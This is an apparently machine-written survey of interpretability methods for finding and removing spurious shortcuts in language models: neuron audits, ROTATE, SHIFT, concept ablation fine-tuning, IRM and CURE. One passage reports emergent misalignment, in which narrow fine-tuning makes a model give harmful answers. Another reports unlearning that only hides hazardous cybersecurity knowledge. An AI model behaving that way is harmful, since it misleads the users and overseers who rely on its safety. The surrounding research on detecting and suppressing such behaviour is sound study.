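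In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of it. New preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B estimated that roughly 90% of "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be extensions of one idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

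The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many of the weaker activations one includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata presents the figure as a rough guide and the essay as a working hypothesis.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supports part of the argument. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) grouped the activity of each expert neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B into "modes" according to the circuits the neuron took part in. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were polysemantic. Neurons had most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their activations. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert activations on every pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

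In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for both the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron promotes the token "John" in both cases.

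Not everyone accepts the new picture. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the most detailed reply so far, extends the sparsity test to 23 open models. It measures how many neurons a model must keep on each token to avoid raising its loss by more than 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000 while the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. OLMo 7B, which is close in size to the models that Ali and colleagues pruned, needs about 105,000. These figures show that many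 neurons contribute to each prediction, but not how many functions each neuron has. inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90% claim.

Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is needed more, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

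Pruning a neuron that has only one meaning can still harm other tasks, because the model may use that meaning in several of them. The "John" neuron has one meaning but at least two unrelated uses, and deleting it would weaken support for the right answer in both. Similarly, a neuron that only promotes "yes" helps on every question where "yes" is correct. Shone and Dunlap's 1% figure concerns concepts that a neuron contributes at the same moment, so most neurons could still serve many tasks. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so removing just one might not be enough.

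The 2026 findings make the DSM hypothesis easier to check. If researchers can describe most neurons in one sentence and predict when they fire, they can read the descriptions of the neurons that Ali and colleagues pruned. Descriptions mostly like "the answer is a single word" would suggest format neurons, whereas descriptions mostly about particular film stars would suggest something closer to a shortcut.

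### Splitting a neuron into channels

If some neurons mix concepts, researchers could remove one concept and keep the rest. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) proposes a way to do this using only the model's weights. They noticed that neurons known to carry a single concept affect a few tokens strongly and most tokens hardly at all. Their method, ROTATE, searches for directions close to a neuron's weight vector that have this property. After finding one such "channel", it masks the tokens the channel strongly affects and searches again, for 50 searches in all.

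To remove a channel v, scaled to length 1, they subtract the part of w that points along it:

w_new = w − (w · v) v

Removing a channel this way selectively disabled the matching part of the neuron's behaviour. To test whether the channels describe real behaviour, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model write texts that fit each channel's description, then checked whether the neuron fired more strongly on them than on neutral texts. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, 71% of channels passed, compared with 49% for the better of two methods based on sparse autoencoders and 25% for a random baseline. The autoencoders were at some disadvantage because they had been trained to describe the residual stream, not individual neurons.

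ROTATE finds the parts of a neuron but can't tell which part is spurious. Someone still has to make that judgment.

### Sparse autoencoders and the profession classifier

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is a "feature", and its strength f is zero on most inputs. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, even where neurons don't. To suppress a feature, they subtract its term from the state and leave the rest unchanged.

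In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features to counter a shortcut they had planted in a classifier. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using the internal states of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labeled by profession and gender. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could not learn from the labels whether profession or gender mattered.

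Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Use an attribution method to find the features that most affect the classifier's output.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier with those features still switched off.

The attribution step found 67 features, and the human judge rejected 55 of them, mostly because they concerned gender. The next table shows approximate results on a test set with equal numbers of male and female nurses and professors. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

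| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 87% | 24% |
| 55 neurons removed | 76% | 73% | 42% |
| 55 features removed (SHIFT) | 89% | 54% | 76% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93% | 52% | 89% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93% | 49% | 92% |

SHIFT with retraining nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although its training set contained no examples that broke the spurious correlation. Accuracy rose in the worst group while the link between answers and gender almost vanished, so improved answer balance can't explain the result. Removing random features had no effect.

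The neurons in the second row had an unfair advantage, because Marks and colleagues chose them by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data, which SHIFT never used. They still did much worse. But matching the number of units doesn't match the amount of information, because one feature can combine small contributions from hundreds of neurons. Their "neurons" also seem to be single entries in the vectors that layers output, not the hidden MLP units that Ali and colleagues prune. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with hidden MLP neurons as with autoencoder features. A fairer comparison would rerun SHIFT on hidden neurons, with a person judging them one at a time.

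The more important difference between SHIFT and DSM pruning may be that SHIFT uses attribution only to shortlist features, and a human then judges which ones to remove. DSM pruning removes the units with the largest effect on the answer. On this classifier, that rule would remove profession features along with gender features, because both drive the prediction.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) turned this experiment into one of the tests in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. The test replaces the human judge with an automatic selection of features and reports the share of the possible improvement that removing them achieves:

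score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

By this measure, SHIFT without retraining would score about (89 − 62)/(93 − 62) = 0.87 in the table above, and the neurons would score 0.45. More broadly, the benchmark found that autoencoders that do better on standard measures, such as accurate reconstruction with few features, are not reliably better at practical tasks. One design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, did slightly worse on the standard measures but clearly better at separating concepts. The success of feature removal therefore depends on which autoencoder is used.

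### Suppressing a concept during fine-tuning

SHIFT repairs a classifier that has already learned the shortcut. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) instead try to stop the model from learning it. They look for directions in the model's internal states that correspond to an unwanted concept, using either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the states vary most. During fine-tuning, they remove these directions from the state on every pass, with the same kind of projection that ROTATE applies to weights. Fine-tuning then has to lower the training error without using the concept. Afterward they stop removing the directions, so the finished model runs as usual.

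Two of the three tasks that Casademunt and colleagues used are multiple-choice problems in which a spurious cue points to the right answer throughout the training data. As in the example of the nurses and professors, the training data gives ordinary fine-tuning no basis for favoring the intended rule over the cue. They report that ablation steered models away from the cue without changing the training examples.

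The third task concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Ablating the relevant directions during training made these answers about ten times rarer, with no loss of performance on the training task. As with SHIFT, someone has to recognise the unwanted concept among the candidate directions, so the method can't remove a shortcut that doesn't correspond to a direction a person can identify.

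### Can a removed shortcut return?

Many models are trained further after an edit, and that training may undo the edit. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) pruned the neurons most strongly associated with a concept and then retrained the models. Performance recovered quickly. The concept reappeared partly in earlier layers and partly in neurons that already responded to similar concepts.

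Relearning the concept helped the models fit their retraining data, so the result doesn't mean that every pruned shortcut will return. A shortcut should return most easily if the new data contains the same spurious correlation. If someone prunes a sentiment model and then fine-tunes it on reviews in which the same names still predict sentiment, the model may soon rely on those names again, perhaps through neurons that the first search didn't flag.

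A model may also keep what an edit seems to have erased. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of ordinary models with those of models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Hiding a shortcut might be enough, since the aim is only to stop it from affecting answers, but later training would have less to rebuild if it restored the shortcut.

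### Learning only what holds everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) doesn't look inside the model at all. It needs training data from at least two "environments" in which the spurious correlation differs in strength, and it discourages the model from using any pattern that isn't equally reliable in both. If L_e is the ordinary loss in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies all the model's logits, the usual version minimises:

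sum over environments of [ L_e + λ (dL_e/dw)² ], with the derivative taken at w = 1

The derivative is zero when the model's confidence is right for that environment. Suppose a cue agrees with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. A classifier that relies on the cue alone should be 70% confident in the first and 90% confident in the second, which requires logits of 0.85 and 2.20, but it can have only one logit for both. At a logit of 1.39, or 80% confidence, the derivatives are +0.14 and −0.14. With λ = 100, the penalty is about 3.8, while the two ordinary losses add up to only 1.0. A cue that agrees with the label 80% of the time in both environments would give the same total ordinary loss but no penalty.

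*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* tests this on text. The researchers froze DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and trained only a linear classifier on its output. They created spurious cues in three ways. In the first, the label determined which word they inserted. In the second, a hidden factor influenced both the label and the inserted word. In the third, they inserted nothing but selected texts in which an existing feature tended to agree with the label. They reversed the pattern in the test data. The table gives accuracy in percent with ordinary training and then with IRM.

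| Source of the cue | Helpfulness of book reviews | Topic of news articles | Genre of film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Hidden factor | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRM did better in all nine cases. On data like the training data, it lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points, as one would expect from a method that gives up a cue that still helps there.

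The researchers also used Bias in Bios, with ten pairs of professions. The person's gender matched the profession's stereotype 99% of the time in one environment, 80% in the other, and never in the test data. Average accuracy rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. It rose from 35.0% to 83.6% for physicians and nurses, and from 8.4% to 47.1% for attorneys and paralegals, which is still slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

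Both studies use these biographies, but the IRM results are not comparable with SHIFT's. Every training example in the SHIFT experiment fitted the stereotype, so IRM could not have helped there. It needs more exceptions to the stereotype in one environment than in the other, because two environments with identical correlations give the same result as ordinary training. The researchers used the gender labels to create that difference. Anyone with such labels could also balance the data directly, which is simpler, but the study doesn't compare IRM with that approach.

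Actors' names were a harder test. The researchers inserted Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones, and varied how reliably the names indicated a review's sentiment.

| Test reviews | Ordinary training | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Name agrees with the review | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Original text | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Name contradicts the review | 57.4 | 67.1 |

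IRM greatly reduced the effect of the names but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by four points. A weaker penalty (λ = 10) avoided most of that loss but left most of the shortcut in place. By contrast, when Eshuijs and colleagues ablated attention heads in their GPT-2 classifier, accuracy on unaltered reviews hardly changed. Removal can therefore be more precise than retraining once a shortcut's location is known, although the two experiments used different models and the names appeared at different rates.

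All of these environments were artificial. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* notes that earlier studies found little or no benefit from IRM when the environments were natural, such as the text genres in MNLI. The benefits appeared when researchers built environments that differed in a known bias. In theory, researchers can use IRM without knowing the shortcut, but in practice they usually have to know it well enough to divide the data.

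### Removing concepts from the representation

*CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses shortcuts based on what a text is about. If most restaurant reviews that discuss food are positive, a classifier may learn to associate food with positive reviews and label a complaint about soggy breading positive. CURE leaves the language model frozen and adds small networks after it. One of them, the content extractor, learns to transform the model's output so that a separate classifier can no longer tell which concept the text is about. That objective alone would reward the extractor for erasing all information, so CURE also trains a "reversal network" to reconstruct the original output from the transformed one and penalizes the extractor when the reconstruction is poor. Without this safeguard, accuracy in one experiment fell from 91.5% to 79.8%.

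A final network maps the original output x and the extracted content x_c into a new space and pulls them together:

loss = max(0, 1 − cos(x, x_c) − M)

The cosine measures how similar the two are after mapping. With M = 0.2, the loss is zero once the similarity reaches 0.8, so a smaller M removes more of the concept. Kocak and colleagues can also reverse the loss to strengthen a shortcut, which may be useful if a model will only see data like its training data.

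The CURE paper describes the method as unsupervised, but it depends on GPT-4o to label the concept of each text. The experiments trained models on texts with the concepts most strongly associated with one label and tested them on texts with the most weakly associated concepts. The table gives accuracy on that test with ordinary training and with CURE.

| Model | IMDB film reviews | Yelp business reviews |
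|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 78.83 → 83.50 | 89.25 → 91.50 |
| MPNet | 79.33 → 81.50 | 89.00 → 90.75 |
| DistilBERT | 81.67 → 84.00 | 89.75 → 92.00 |

The figures are consistent with test sets of 600 IMDB reviews and 400 Yelp reviews. If the method changes 10% of answers, the standard error of each gain is about 1.3 points on IMDB and 1.6 on Yelp. Only RoBERTa's gain on IMDB is therefore convincing by itself, though the fact that all six changes are positive is some evidence that the method helps.

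A simpler explanation for that largest gain is that CURE corrected the model's bias toward one answer. Kocak and colleagues highlight a rise of about ten points in RoBERTa's F1 score, from 74.85 to 84.51. Together with the accuracies and the 300 reviews in each class, these scores imply that accuracy rose from 63% to 90% on one class and fell from 95% to 77% on the other, so the original model strongly favored one answer. If its scores follow the same kind of bell curves as in the earlier SST-2 example, moving the threshold between "positive" and "negative" to the best position would give an accuracy of about 83.5%, the same as CURE achieved. For DistilBERT, the same calculation shows small gains on both classes, so this explanation doesn't cover every result.

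CURE's test is also milder than the others. The cue points to the wrong answer in the IRM experiments, and does so half the time in SHIFT's balanced test. CURE's test reviews are about different concepts from its training reviews, so the learned associations mostly don't apply. A better test would use negative reviews about food.

### Requirements of each approach

The methods differ most in what a person must contribute. SHIFT and concept ablation require someone who can recognise the shortcut, IRM requires a suitable division of the data, and CURE requires labels for the concepts that might mislead the model. The masks that Meissner and colleagues trained on BERT need less human input because a weak model supplies the training signal, but they raised its score on HANS by only about six points.

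| Approach | Knowledge of the shortcut | Data | Tested out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSM pruning | none | about ten labeled examples | not reported |
| SHIFT | a person must recognise its features | the task's training set and a trained autoencoder | yes, with the cue uninformative |
| Concept ablation during fine-tuning | a person must recognise its direction | the task's training set and a way to find directions | yes, on tasks with spurious cues |
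| Invariant risk minimisation | enough to form groups in which its strength differs | at least 1,000 texts per group in the smallest experiments | yes, with the cue reversed |
| CURE | the kind of concept to label | a concept label for every training text | yes, but with new concepts instead of misleading ones |
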